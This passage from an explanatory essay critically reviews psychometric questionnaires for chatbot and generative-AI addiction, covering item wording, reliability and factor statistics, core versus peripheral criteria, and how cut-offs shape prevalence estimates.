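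Researchers add up all the items with equal weight, so someone can score above the midpoint without reporting any harm. Suppose a user thinks about a chatbot constantly, gets irritable without it, hides how much they use it, and fully agrees with the other non-harm items too. They sleep well, keep up their hobbies, finish their work on time and have no problems from using it, so they completely reject the four harm items. If each item is scored from 1 to 5, their total is 7 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 39 out of 55. Their mean is about 3.5, above the midpoint of 3.

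A second invented user, with the opposite pattern, has lost sleep and hobbies, put off necessary work and kept using AI despite the problems it causes, but rejects the other seven items. Their score is 4 × 5 + 7 × 1 = 27, a mean of about 2.5. This user reports all of the harms but scores 12 points lower than the first, who reports none.

Few people would answer in such an extreme way, since someone who loses sleep over a chatbot probably also thinks about it a lot. But milder versions of this pattern are quite possible, and the total score alone doesn't show them. Researchers who still have the individual answers could report the four harm items separately.

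Descriptions of the PCUS's response scale are also inconsistent. Vasiliu describes four options, from 1 for strong disagreement to 4 for strong agreement, but gives the possible totals as 11 to 55, although 11 items with a maximum of 4 each can total no more than 44. Tiring and İslamoğlu also describe the original as running from 1 to 4, but gave their own Turkish participants five options. Fang and colleagues print a five-point version in their appendix, but give the range as 1 to 4 in one place in the main text.

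The most likely explanation is that the original had four points and later researchers added a fifth. Two of the accounts describe four points, and a total of 55 makes sense only for the five-point version. A person who answers 3 to everything scores 33 on either version, but this means agreeing with every statement on the four-point scale and choosing the neutral middle on the five-point one. Anyone comparing PCUS scores from two studies therefore has to check which version each study used.

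### The Generative AI Dependency Scale

*Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025), a master's thesis at Singapore Management University, also began with research on internet and smartphone addiction but did more to adapt it to AI. According to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026), the developers of Goh's scale drafted 30 items, revised them to fit features of AI such as content generation and help with decisions, and cut them to 11. The published version reports six studies with 1,333 people from the United States and Singapore, whereas the thesis reported 1,223 people.

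The developers dropped tolerance because someone who uses generative AI more every month may simply have become better at using it. This avoids a problem with the PCUS, which adds points for spending more time on the chatbot, whatever the reason.

They also removed mood regulation because they thought it overlapped too much with negative consequences. That is harder to follow, since a person can calm down by talking to a chatbot and suffer no bad consequences. Removing it was still useful in one way, because users no longer gain points just for seeking comfort.

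The final form has three items on preoccupation with AI, four on negative consequences and four on withdrawal. People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5. The form has no separate group for failed attempts to cut down, although compulsive use was one of the developers' starting ideas. Impaired control is central to behavioural addiction, so "dependency" is a better name for this scale than "addiction".

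As with the PCUS, someone who fully agrees with the seven items on preoccupation and withdrawal and rejects all four on negative consequences scores 39 out of 55. The items on negative consequences are also narrower than those in the PCUS. They cover performance and belief in one's own abilities, so a person whose marriage is suffering has no item on which to report it.

Goh found that people with higher scores procrastinated more, had more cognitive failures (everyday lapses of attention and memory), did worse on tasks and scored lower on critical thinking. They were also lonelier, less clear about who they were and more afraid of missing out. Their basic psychological needs, such as feeling competent and connected to others, were less well met. Goh concludes that dependency is more than excessive use and reflects a mismatch between people's needs and how they try to meet them.

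These correlations fit that explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. A student who leaves an essay until the last night has more reason to use ChatGPT than one who started a week earlier, so procrastination could lead to dependency instead of resulting from it. Some of the link with poor performance is also expected, because people get a higher dependency score if they say AI has harmed their performance.

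### Common faults in the wording

*GAI Dependence Scale*, by Zhang, Leng and Xu, presents a 19-item scale of dependence on generative AI. Several of the items could apply to any useful tool. One concerns being "unable to complete tasks perfectly" without generative AI, which an accountant could also say about a spreadsheet. Another is about copying AI output to save time, which may be bad practice in an exam but is the reason to use AI for a standard letter.

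A quick way to check whether an item measures harm is to replace the AI in it with something ordinary. "I feel uncomfortable without my spreadsheet" sounds like a normal complaint from an office worker, while "I have lied to my family about how much I use my spreadsheet" sounds like a problem. Items that still sound harmless after the swap mostly measure usefulness, and people who have found good uses for AI will score high on them. These items may still belong in a scale of reliance, as long as nobody reads the total as a sign of harm.

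Other items require people to work out cause and effect. The PCUS includes "I lost interest in previously enjoyable activities due to using the chatbot", and Zhang and colleagues include "I'm less creative due to the frequent use of GAI". To answer properly, respondents would need to know how they would have turned out without the chatbot. Depression also makes people lose interest in things, and a depressed person may turn to a chatbot because nothing else appeals. The adolescents who took the AI Dependence Scale took it twice, and according to Vasiliu, anxiety and depression were linked to later AI dependence, but AI dependence was not linked to later anxiety or depression. If that is typical, some people who blame the chatbot for their lost interests lost them before they became dependent on it.

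Deleting "due to" isn't enough, because an item that said only "I have lost interest in activities I used to enjoy" would also pick up depressed respondents who never use AI. It works better to ask about an event that people could see was connected to their AI use, such as missing an appointment while in the middle of a chat. Broader changes, such as becoming less creative, should be measured with tests or with studies that follow people over time.

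Words such as "excessive" and "overuse" imply that there is a problem before the person has answered. One PCUS item reads "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of the chatbot." Someone may disagree because they sleep well, because they sleep badly for another reason, or because they chat until three every morning and don't consider that excessive. All three get the same low score, even though the third is the most important to identify in screening.

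The opposite error is also possible. Zhang and colleagues include the item "Overusing GAI has a negative impact on my learning and work." Someone who has never overused AI could agree with this as a general truth, just as a moderate drinker might agree that drinking too much would be bad for their work.

Many items lack a time frame. "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" could refer to last week or to a few days three years ago. The DSM-5 criteria and ICD-11 both normally use a twelve-month period. Without such a limit, a person who once failed to cut down but later succeeded can still truthfully agree. This makes the item poorly suited to measuring recovery, or to a trial such as the one by Fang and colleagues, in which people answered at the start and again after four weeks.

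Agreement scales also cause trouble when an item is about how often something happens. A user who rates the sleep item 4 out of 5 could mean that they lose sleep on most nights, that they lose a little sleep now and then, or that they are fairly sure the chatbot is to blame. Some statements also specify a frequency. The PCUS item on preoccupation contains the word "constantly", so a person who thinks about the chatbot several times a day might disagree with it.

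The PUCAI-6 uses frequencies instead, from "very rarely" to "very often", which is an improvement, but it has no "never" option. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* quotes one of its items, which is about trying unsuccessfully to cut down. A person who has never wanted to cut down has to choose "very rarely", the same answer as someone who tried once and failed.

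Some items also don't apply to everyone who answers them. In the Turkish study by Alkan and colleagues, 48 of the 640 participants did not use AI tools but still rated statements about discomfort when generative AI was unavailable. Similarly, regular users who have never gone a day without a chatbot can only guess at their answers to items that begin "I would feel", and their guesses may reflect their general anxiety more than the effect of losing the chatbot.

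### Two items rewritten

The PCUS item on sleep has most of these faults: it assumes excessive use, makes the respondent judge the cause, has no time frame and uses an agreement scale. A repaired version might read:

> In the past 30 days, on how many nights were you still using a chatbot an hour or more after you had planned to be asleep?
>
> None / 1–3 / 4–8 / 9–15 / 16 or more

This wording lets people report what happened without deciding whether it was excessive. Someone who chats until three every morning will be in the top group if they had meant to go to bed earlier. But late nights alone are not functional impairment, so a second question should cover how many days the person was too tired to do their work, studies or household tasks properly.

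The new version would still count a student finishing an essay at one in the morning, or an insomniac who chats because they can't sleep anyway. Designers could ask what the person was using the chatbot for and whether they had tried to stop. Cognitive interviews would show whether people with irregular working hours can make sense of "planned to be asleep".

The item from Zhang and colleagues about completing tasks perfectly needs a different repair, because the fault lies mainly in what it measures. Most people do some tasks less well without their usual tools. To detect over-reliance, the question should be about things people could once do without AI:

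> In the past 30 days, how many times did you try to do a task without AI that you used to manage on your own, and find that you could no longer do it?
>
> Never / Once / 2–3 times / 4 times or more / I did not try to do any such task without AI

An accountant who works more slowly without AI but still finishes the accounts would answer "never", but a programmer who during an outage can no longer write a function they used to write from memory would not. The last option separates people who coped without AI from people who never tried. An ordinary agreement scale would mix the two groups. Many people may never have tried, and researchers can't assume they have kept their skills.

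Rewritten questions like these are longer, and most people will answer "none" or "never" to them. Scores will therefore cluster at the bottom of the scale, which is inconvenient for designers who want to spread respondents out. This matters less for screening, because most chatbot users are not expected to have a disorder.

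## Testing reliability and structure

Once designers have settled the wording, they give the questionnaire to several hundred people and analyse the answers. Their papers typically report that the questionnaire is reliable, that its proposed structure fits the answers well, and sometimes that it works equally well for men and women. These statistics describe how the answers relate to one another, so researchers can calculate them without knowing whether anyone in the sample has lost sleep, failed an exam or fallen out with a partner.

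### Cronbach's alpha

Reliability means consistency. The most common measure of it is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. The standardised version depends on only two numbers, the number of items (k) and the average correlation between pairs of items (r):

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Suppose a questionnaire has 11 items, as the PCUS does, and the average correlation between them is 0.45. The top of the fraction is 11 × 0.45 = 4.95, the bottom is 1 + 10 × 0.45 = 5.5, and alpha is 0.90. That is well above 0.70, the level above which Jakobsson, Björling and colleagues (2026), in *The Swedish version of the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale*, treat alpha as acceptable. But the formula doesn't take into account what the items are about, so 11 statements about enjoying football would also give 0.90 if their average correlation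 were 0.45.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is only 0.20, five items give an alpha of 0.56, but 37 items give 0.90. Designers can raise it further by asking nearly the same question twice, which adds little information. Jakobsson and colleagues left "I felt lonely" out of a depression questionnaire because it was so close to "I felt alone".

A high alpha also doesn't show that all the items measure the same thing. A ten-item form might have five items on emotional attachment to a chatbot and five on using it for homework, with correlations of 0.6 between items on the same subject and only 0.2 between items on different subjects. The average correlation over all 45 pairs would be about 0.38, giving an alpha of 0.86, even though the total mixes two different kinds of reliance.

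A low alpha is more informative, because it is a sign that the items have little in common or that people answered carelessly. Many papers also report McDonald's omega, a similar measure that doesn't assume every item measures the trait equally well. Some report test–retest reliability, which is found by having the same people fill in the form again a few weeks later. If their scores barely change, the form is measuring something more lasting than that day's mood. It may still be measuring the wrong thing, since keen users can be wrongly scored as addicted both times.

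### Factor analysis

Exploratory factor analysis finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and treats each group as the result of one underlying factor. Every item gets a loading on each factor, which is near 0 if the two are barely linked and near 1 if the link is very strong. The researchers decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. A name such as "withdrawal" is their interpretation of the items in the factor, and another team might call the same factor "convenience".

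In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor. Software then calculates how closely this model reproduces the correlations in the data. Most papers report the four fit indices below. The limits come from Jakobsson and colleagues and from *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PUGenAIS-9, a nine-item questionnaire on generative AI.

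| Index | What it describes | Limit in Sun and colleagues | Limit in Jakobsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | How much better the model is than one in which the items are unrelated (1 is best) | 0.90 or more | Above 0.95 |
| TLI | The same comparison, with a penalty for complicated models (1 is about the best) | 0.90 or more | Above 0.95 |
| RMSEA | How far the model misses, allowing for its complexity (0 is best) | 0.07 or less | Below 0.06 |
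| SRMR | The typical gap between the correlations in the model and in the data (0 is best) | 0.08 or less | Below 0.08 |

The limits are conventions, and as the table shows, a questionnaire can pass in one paper and fail in another. A poor fit is a good reason to reject a proposed structure, but a good fit is weaker evidence for it, because several structures may fit the same answers well. The indices also don't depend on what the researchers call the factors. If nine items fit a single factor, that factor could be addiction, enthusiasm for AI or a general tendency to agree with statements.

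### Measurement invariance

Before comparing the scores of two groups, such as Chinese and American users, researchers need evidence that the questionnaire works the same way in both. This is called measurement invariance, and they usually test it in three steps:

- configural invariance: the same items belong together in both groups
- metric invariance: each item has the same loading in both groups
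- scalar invariance: people with the same underlying level of the problem give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to

At each step, the researchers require more of the model to be the same for both groups and check how much worse it fits. Sun and colleagues, for example, accept a drop of up to 0.010 in the comparative fit index (CFI).

Scalar invariance matters most for comparing averages. If people in one country are reluctant to choose the ends of a scale, their average score can differ from another country's even when users in both have equally serious problems. If only a few items work differently, researchers can let those items vary between the groups and base the comparison on the rest. This is called partial invariance. Even full invariance doesn't show that a score means addiction, because the questionnaire could mismeasure addiction in the same way in every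 group.

### How Sun and colleagues tested PUGenAIS-9

Sun and colleagues used all of these methods. They criticised earlier AI addiction scales for assuming from the start that AI use leads to addiction, for using inadequate samples, for developing and checking a questionnaire on the same people, and for not testing invariance.

The researchers started with the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder and wrote 40 items. They also drew on existing AI questionnaires, interviews with 12 people and two focus groups. However, they sorted what participants said under nine headings taken from the gaming criteria.

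For the first survey, the researchers recruited 1,508 adults in China and the United States through the online platforms Credamo and Prolific. A 31-item version with nine factors, one for each criterion, had a CFI of 0.968, a TLI of 0.957 and an SRMR of 0.027, all within the researchers' limits. Its RMSEA of 0.080 exceeded their limit of 0.07, although they describe the overall fit as excellent.

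The short form keeps the item with the highest loading for each criterion. This covers every criterion, but it favours the item most typical of its group, which may not be the one that best identifies people in trouble. The items cover the past year. The table lists them in order of mean answer, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement.

| Gaming criterion | Item, in short | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
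| Preoccupation | Found it difficult not to use generative AI while doing something else | 2.70 |
| Escape | Used it to take their mind off problems | 2.51 |
| Failed attempts at control | Tried to use it less, but failed | 2.21 |
| Withdrawal | Felt insecure without access to it | 2.16 |
| Continued use despite problems | Got distracted at school or work by thoughts of using it | 2.00 |
| Deception | Hid their use from others | 1.95 |
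| Tolerance | Felt dissatisfied because they wanted more time with it | 1.93 |
| Loss of interest | Neglected hobbies, sports or other activities for it | 1.82 |
| Lost or endangered relationship, job or schooling | Had serious problems at school or work from spending too much time on it | 1.60 |

Unlike the PCUS, this form has an item on serious problems at school or work, and fewer people agreed with it than with any other item. Some items don't fit their criterion well. The preoccupation item is about control, and the item for continued use despite problems is about distraction. The deception item would also pick up a student whose teacher has banned AI, or an employee whose colleagues look down on it, whether or not they use it compulsively.

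Sun and colleagues then gave the short form to a new sample of 1,426 people. Using new people is good practice because a structure found in one set of answers may partly reflect chance. The CFI was 0.948, the TLI 0.931, the RMSEA 0.045 and the SRMR 0.038. All four meet the researchers' own cutoffs, but the CFI and TLI fall short of the 0.95 that Jakobsson and colleagues require.

The form passed every invariance test for men and women. Between China and the United States, it passed the configural test, partly passed the metric test, and failed the full scalar test, so the researchers let four items differ between the countries. These results only partly confirm that the form is stable across nationality, although the researchers write in their abstract that the tests confirmed it. Anyone comparing raw totals from the two countries should therefore be cautious.

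### Profiles, networks and predictors

The researchers next used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. They settled on four groups, which they called minimal, low, moderate and high risk. The high-risk group made up 5% to 10% of each sample.

The groups seem to differ more in degree than in kind. People in the higher groups scored higher on all nine items, and the items ranked in much the same order in every group, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the form measures one dimension. The number of groups is also uncertain. One statistical test favoured four groups, but other indices continued to improve with five and six. The analysis doesn't show a natural boundary where the high-risk group begins.

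American and Chinese participants were distributed very differently across the groups. Of the 726 Americans in the second sample, 68% were in either the lowest or the highest group, while 80% of the 700 Chinese participants were in the two middle ones. Americans may really be more divided between people with no problem and people with a serious one. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese participants were more reluctant to choose extreme answers, and that explanation is hard to rule out given the failed scalar test.

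In a network analysis, each item is a point, and a line between two points represents the correlation that remains after accounting for the other items. Withdrawal, tolerance, failed attempts to cut down, distraction and serious problems at work or school had strong connections. Preoccupation and escape had the weakest connections, although they had the highest average scores. Sun and colleagues note that studies of gaming disorder have also found conflict, withdrawal and tolerance to be central.

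Sun and colleagues found that scores correlated most strongly with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.52, followed by rumination, or dwelling on one's feelings, at 0.40. Stress (0.30) and loneliness (0.24) were also linked to higher scores, but skill with generative AI was not. They conclude that problematic AI use resembles an "emotionally vulnerable" subtype of gaming disorder, in which anxious or depressed people play to escape their feelings.

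The evidence for this emotional explanation is mixed. Using AI for emotional support correlated with the score at 0.27, compared with 0.23 for creative work and 0.22 for repetitive tasks. One would expect a larger gap if the problem were mainly emotional. Sun and colleagues also write that the predictors reflect functional impairment, but they cite measures such as discomfort with technology, which isn't the same as losing the ability to work or study.

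### Whether gaming criteria can test for a gaming-like disorder

PUGenAIS-9 is built on gaming criteria, so it can't easily show whether problematic AI use resembles gaming disorder. But people could have rejected its items, so the results do show that some people report several of these experiences with AI, and that people who report one tend to report others.

But the form was unlikely to reveal how AI use differs from gaming, because Sun and colleagues took all its headings from the gaming criteria. The similar network is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since a network can contain only the items researchers put into it. Some of the wording is borrowed too. The tolerance item is almost the same as one in the Social Media Disorder Scale, a nine-item form that other researchers had also built from the gaming criteria.

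A better test would include items on lost skills and on harmless delegation to check whether they form factors of their own. Researchers could also give the same people a gaming questionnaire and recruit patients with diagnosed gaming disorder for comparison. Sun and colleagues did none of this. They acknowledge that they surveyed people only once and can't tell whether AI use causes lasting problems.

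### Core and peripheral criteria

Another drawback of borrowing the gaming criteria is that some of them may not indicate a problem even in people who play games. Charlton and Danforth (2007), in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, asked 442 players of massively multiplayer online games about symptoms of addiction. Factor analysis separated the answers into two groups.

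Charlton and Danforth called the first factor addiction. It contained the core criteria: conflict, withdrawal, relapse and behavioural salience (the game dominates what a person does). They called the second factor engagement and regarded it as non-pathological. It contained cognitive salience (thinking about the game a lot), tolerance and euphoria. These criteria are peripheral because they also describe keen players who are doing fine.

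The pattern of answers suggested that players meet the peripheral criteria before the core ones. Those who met all the core criteria played significantly more hours a week than those who met only peripheral ones. Because the players answered only once, the study doesn't show that keen players go on to become addicted.

The distinction between core and peripheral criteria is useful for chatbots too. A novelist who thinks all day about a plot she is developing with an AI system, and spends longer on it every week, meets two peripheral criteria. If she has also tried to stop several times and her partner has moved out because of it, she meets two core criteria. An unweighted total, such as the PCUS score, counts all four criteria equally.

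Recent studies of social media have found a similar division. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, gave the Bergen scale and the Social Media Disorder Scale to 2,761 adolescents in Spain. On both scales, a model that separated a peripheral factor (salience and tolerance) from a core factor fitted better than a one-factor model. Higher core scores were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, while higher peripheral scores were associated with less of all three and with greater life satisfaction.

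People who scored high on one set of Bergen items also tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.74. The opposite results therefore probably mean that among teenagers with the *same* core score, those who think about social media more are doing slightly better. They don't mean that teenagers preoccupied with social media are generally happier.

### The school study of 190,335 pupils

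Ciudad-Fernández and several of the same colleagues then tested the distinction in a much larger sample. Their paper, *The Social Media Disorder Scale assesses a bidimensional construct*, appeared in a journal as *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026). They reanalysed answers to the Social Media Disorder Scale from 190,335 pupils, with a mean age of 13.6, in a 2017 school survey of 40 countries.

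In most regions, the model that separated salience and tolerance from the other seven items fitted better than the one-factor model, but the improvement was very small when all regions were combined.

| Index | One factor | Core and peripheral factors |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| TLI | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| RMSEA | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| SRMR | 0.042 | 0.038 |

Both models easily pass even the stricter limits. With so many pupils, a statistical test can detect a difference that hardly matters in practice. The fit indices alone therefore give little reason to prefer two factors, and a researcher who had tried only the one-factor model would have reported an excellent fit.

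Core scores were more closely linked to wellbeing than peripheral scores, which offers some further support for separating the factors. Peripheral scores had negligible links or none with psychological problems, sleep problems and life satisfaction. Core scores had weak links with all three, so a pupil's core score is still a poor indicator of how that pupil is sleeping or feeling. (The abstract describes all three core links as positive, which is odd for life satisfaction unless the researchers reversed its scoring.)

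Only 23% of the model's parameters, such as loadings, were the same across regions, so ranking countries by their average scores is risky. However, an earlier analysis of the same survey, *Cross-national validation of the Social Media Disorder-scale*, concluded that the scale was suitable for comparing young adolescents across many countries. It also found that problematic use was associated with poorer mental wellbeing in almost all of them.

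### How firm the distinction is

Researchers still disagree about whether to split these scales. Jakobsson and colleagues mention a recent meta-analysis covering 17 languages that broadly supported a single factor for the Bergen scale. *Further evidence for the bidimensionality of the components model of addiction* (2023) defended two factors in an exchange with Amendola. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues also describe a study of the Social Media Disorder Scale that divided the criteria differently, grouping relapse and withdrawal with salience and tolerance. Studies also differ on where mood modification belongs. Charlton and Danforth put euphoria among the peripheral criteria, while the Spanish study counted mood modification as core.

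Still, the distinction between core and peripheral symptoms has gained support, even from a study co-authored by Griffiths, who proposed the six components. Jakobsson, Griffiths and their colleagues studied 658 Swedish adolescents and found that the two-factor structure suited the Bergen scale, and that core symptoms were more strongly linked to anxiety and depression. *Core vs. peripheral*, a study by Ciudad-Fernández, Zarco-Alpuente and colleagues that followed adolescents over time, also found that core criteria predicted worse mental health, while peripheral ones were associated with greater life satisfaction.

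Leaving out the peripheral items makes little difference to how a scale ranks people. In the supplement to *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, the core score correlates with the full score at 0.99 for the Social Media Disorder Scale and 0.97 for the Bergen scale. These correlations are high partly because the core items make up most of each full score. A researcher studying whether lonely people score higher would get much the same answer with either version. The choice of version matters more for an individual near a cut-off, who might reach it only because of preoccupation and rising use.

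It is still unclear whether AI questionnaires fit a single factor or a core–peripheral division, and Sun and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two. Their network gives mixed hints, because preoccupation was at the edge, as the theory would suggest, but tolerance was near the centre.

### A questionnaire for addiction to friends

One way to test an addiction questionnaire is to reword it for an activity that hardly anyone considers a disorder. *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2020) did this for seeing friends in person, taking items from four social media questionnaires and replacing "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends". The study was openly satirical, but the researchers registered their methods in advance and copied them from real papers on social media addiction.

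The researchers recruited through 11 British universities, and 807 people completed the 37 items. The questionnaire did well by the usual standards. The answers formed three groups, which they named social rumination, life disruption and affective reactions, with alphas of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.83. When 313 people answered again four weeks later, their old and new scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.86. Scores were also higher among people who spent more hours with friends and, on most measures, among those who took more risks.

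A one-factor model fitted poorly, so Satchell and colleagues departed from their plan and chose a three-factor model, although it did not meet one of the limits they had set. A later confirmatory analysis gave a CFI and a TLI of 0.94, close to the figures for PUGenAIS-9, but the RMSEA was worse, at 0.080.

The researchers used a rule from research on Facebook addiction, counting an answer of 3 or more out of 5 as a symptom. They classified people with symptoms on at least 19 of the 37 items as addicted to their friends. This group included 558 people, or 69% of the sample. Only five people (0.6%) met a stricter rule that required a symptom on every item.

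The 69% shows that a consistent, stable questionnaire can label ordinary behaviour as addiction, but not that every borrowed questionnaire will flag most of the people who take it. The scoring rule partly explains the result, because 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree". The original Facebook questionnaire used frequencies, from "very rarely" to "very often", according to *The Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale*, a study of women with eating disorders. On that scale, a 3 at least suggests that something happens from time to time.

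The choice of items also made a high figure more likely. Eleven of the 37, including "My friends know a lot about me", came from a Facebook questionnaire whose makers had said they were not trying to measure addiction. None of the 37 covers failed attempts to see friends less, the most direct sign of impaired control.

Similar questionnaires about other activities, with different rules, have flagged very few people. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood used a version of the Bergen scale for Instagram in two surveys of 1,204 American adults. Net Influencer reports in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* that 2% of active users met the scale's criteria for a risk of addiction, although 18% said they were addicted. Satchell and colleagues also cite a study of Star Wars card and miniature games, which found that players had motives like those of video gamers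 but could not classify regular players as addicted.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the friend questionnaire. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, compared the questionnaire to an older joke, the mock criteria for "Internet Addiction Disorder" that the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted on a psychology bulletin board in 1995. Goldberg reportedly coined the term in that post.

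The answers to individual items are more informative than the total. People mostly agreed that they often thought about times spent with friends (a mean of 3.88 out of 5) and that seeing friends helped with boredom (3.81). They mostly disagreed that seeing friends had harmed their job or studies (1.97), led them to ignore partners or family (1.99), or caused arguments (1.83). Requiring agreement with at least one of these harms would probably have classified far fewer people as addicts.

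## Setting a cut-off and estimating how many people are affected

Questionnaire scores show no visible break between healthy and ill, so anyone who wants to count cases has to choose a cut-off. That choice can affect the count more than people's answers do. The study that introduced the friend questionnaire classified either 69% or 0.6% of the same people as addicts, depending on how many symptoms it required.

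Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney (2013) got a similar spread in *Argentine tango*, a serious study that assessed about 1,130 tango dancers for dependence on tango in three ways. Under the dependence criteria in DSM-IV (the manual before DSM-5), 45.1% were dependent, compared with 35.9% on a self-rating scale and 6.9% under the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman's criteria. Every dancer who met Goodman's criteria also met the DSM-IV ones.

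Researchers can define a case by counting the criteria a person meets, setting a cut-off on the total score, or using software to sort people into groups. They can also compare the questionnaire with clinical interviews, the only one of these methods that uses a clinician's judgement of each person.

### Counting criteria

The DSM-5 rule for internet gaming disorder can be met by 256 combinations of criteria: 126 with exactly five criteria, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine. Of these, 93 (36%) leave out the criterion about a lost or endangered relationship, job or schooling. That count includes every combination of five or more of the other eight criteria (56 + 28 + 8 + 1).

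Each of the nine criteria is missing from 93 of the combinations, so 36% also leave out preoccupation. These percentages are shares of possible combinations, not of people. Among people who qualify, the share without serious harm to work or relationships could be above 36%, because fewer people report serious problems than report preoccupation, or below it, if most people who meet five criteria meet nearly all of them.

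Little evidence supports using the five-symptom threshold for chatbots. Questionnaire designers who use it this way assume that five symptoms mean the same thing in AI use as in gaming or gambling.

Researchers also have to decide when an answer counts as a symptom. Suppose someone rates nine statements from 1 to 5, giving four of them a 4 and the other five a 3. If a symptom requires a 4, this person has four symptoms, too few to meet the cut-off. If a 3 is enough, they have all nine and meet it.

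### Choosing a total score

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, surveyed 241 students, focusing particularly on frequent AI users. They wrote their own questionnaire, drawing on two internet addiction scales, and divided the total scores into normal use and mild, moderate and severe risk. They put 29.5% of the students at mild risk, 8.3% at moderate risk and none at severe risk. The share reported as at risk of AI addiction could therefore be 38%, 8% or zero, depending on whether the cut-off is set at mild, moderate or severe risk.

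Hu and colleagues use the term "risk level" to avoid implying a diagnosis. They still used the cut-off to select people, inviting everyone at mild or moderate risk to join a six-month exercise programme. Of the 30 students in the final analysis, 24 came from the mild-risk group.

A cut-off on a total score needs some evidence that people just above it differ in an important way from people just below it. Researchers sometimes admit that they have none, and *Addiction-Like Mobile Phone Behavior*, a Swedish study, describes its cut-off as "arbitrarily set at 80%". A cut-off based on rank is worse for estimating prevalence, because counting the top fifth of a sample as cases always gives a prevalence of 20%.

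Other researchers don't use a cut-off. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off points and treats its scores as a matter of degree. Siva, Jeyam and Gandhi (2026), in *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students*, set out to estimate how common dependency was at an Indian medical college, using the 11-item scale that Goh described. They report a median score of 2.1 out of 5 among 695 AI users, close to "disagree". They don't report a percentage of dependent students, which would require a cut-off.

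### Sorting people into statistical profiles

Researchers who use latent profile analysis often treat the share of people in the highest-scoring group as the prevalence. The 5% to 10% estimate from PUGenAIS-9 is an example.

*Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* used the same method on 1,872 undergraduates at six universities and labelled 14.6% of them "high-risk dysregulated users". Three of the six measures that defined the groups were about AI: loss of control, compulsive use and avoidance of academic work. The other three were academic anxiety, sleep problems and psychological distress. Anxious students who sleep badly are therefore more likely to be placed in the high-risk group, even though their anxiety and poor sleep may have nothing to do with chatbots. The researchers acknowledge this by calling the groups profiles of AI use and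 mental health risk, but a reader who sees only the 14.6% could easily mistake it for the rate of AI addiction.

They also named two groups, "anxiety-prone dependent users" (25.7%) and "sleep-disrupted overusers" (19.8%). Counting both as affected too would bring the total to 60%.

A profile analysis has no fixed standard of severity. The researchers in this study standardised every measure, so a high score meant high compared with the other students. Even in a sample where nobody had a disorder, the software could find a group that scored higher than the rest. *Subpopulations of Addictive Behaviors in Different Sample Types* also warns that latent profile analysis and the related latent class analysis may give different results.

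### Comparing the questionnaire with an interview

The best-supported way to set a cut-off is to give people the questionnaire and then have clinicians interview them without knowing their scores. Researchers can use receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis to work out how many real cases each possible cut-off would catch and how many healthy people it would flag by mistake. In *The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)*, Mader and Marmet (2026) used a version of this analysis on a Swiss survey of 5,995 people to set cut-offs for gaming, gambling, social media, shopping and pornography.

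ROC analysis assumes that the reference diagnosis is correct. If the reference is a longer questionnaire, the best cut-off is the one whose results match that questionnaire's most often. *The diagnostic pitfalls of surveys* (Maraz, Király and Demetrovics, 2015) gives the example of the Compulsive Buying Scale, whose makers used people who called themselves compulsive buyers as the reference group. Strictly speaking, a positive result on that scale estimates the chance that someone would call themselves a compulsive buyer.

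No known study compares an AI addiction questionnaire with a clinical interview. Vasiliu, who searched for publications up to January 2026, mentions none in his descriptions of seven questionnaires and calls the current evidence "without clinical correlates". Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call the AIDep-22 a "reliable and valid diagnostic tool", which is too strong a claim for any self-report form. AI addiction is not an official diagnosis, so interviewers would also need to agree on what to look for, and could start with impaired control, functional impairment and distress.

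### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

An interview study gives two figures for each cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the questionnaire flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it does not flag. The probability that someone who scores above the cut-off has the disorder is a third figure, the positive predictive value, which depends on the first two and on how common the disorder is.

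If 10,000 people fill in a questionnaire with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of them have the disorder, the questionnaire flags 180 of the 200 people who have it. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 who don't, or 980 people. The table compares this with a questionnaire whose specificity is 98%.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and have the disorder | 180 | 180 |
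| Flagged but don't have it | 980 | 196 |
| Total flagged | 1,160 | 376 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 48% |
| Apparent prevalence | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| True prevalence | 2% | 2% |

With 90% specificity, most of the people flagged are healthy, so a researcher who treated everyone above the cut-off as affected would overstate the share of people affected almost sixfold. Even with the better questionnaire, slightly more than half of the people flagged are healthy.

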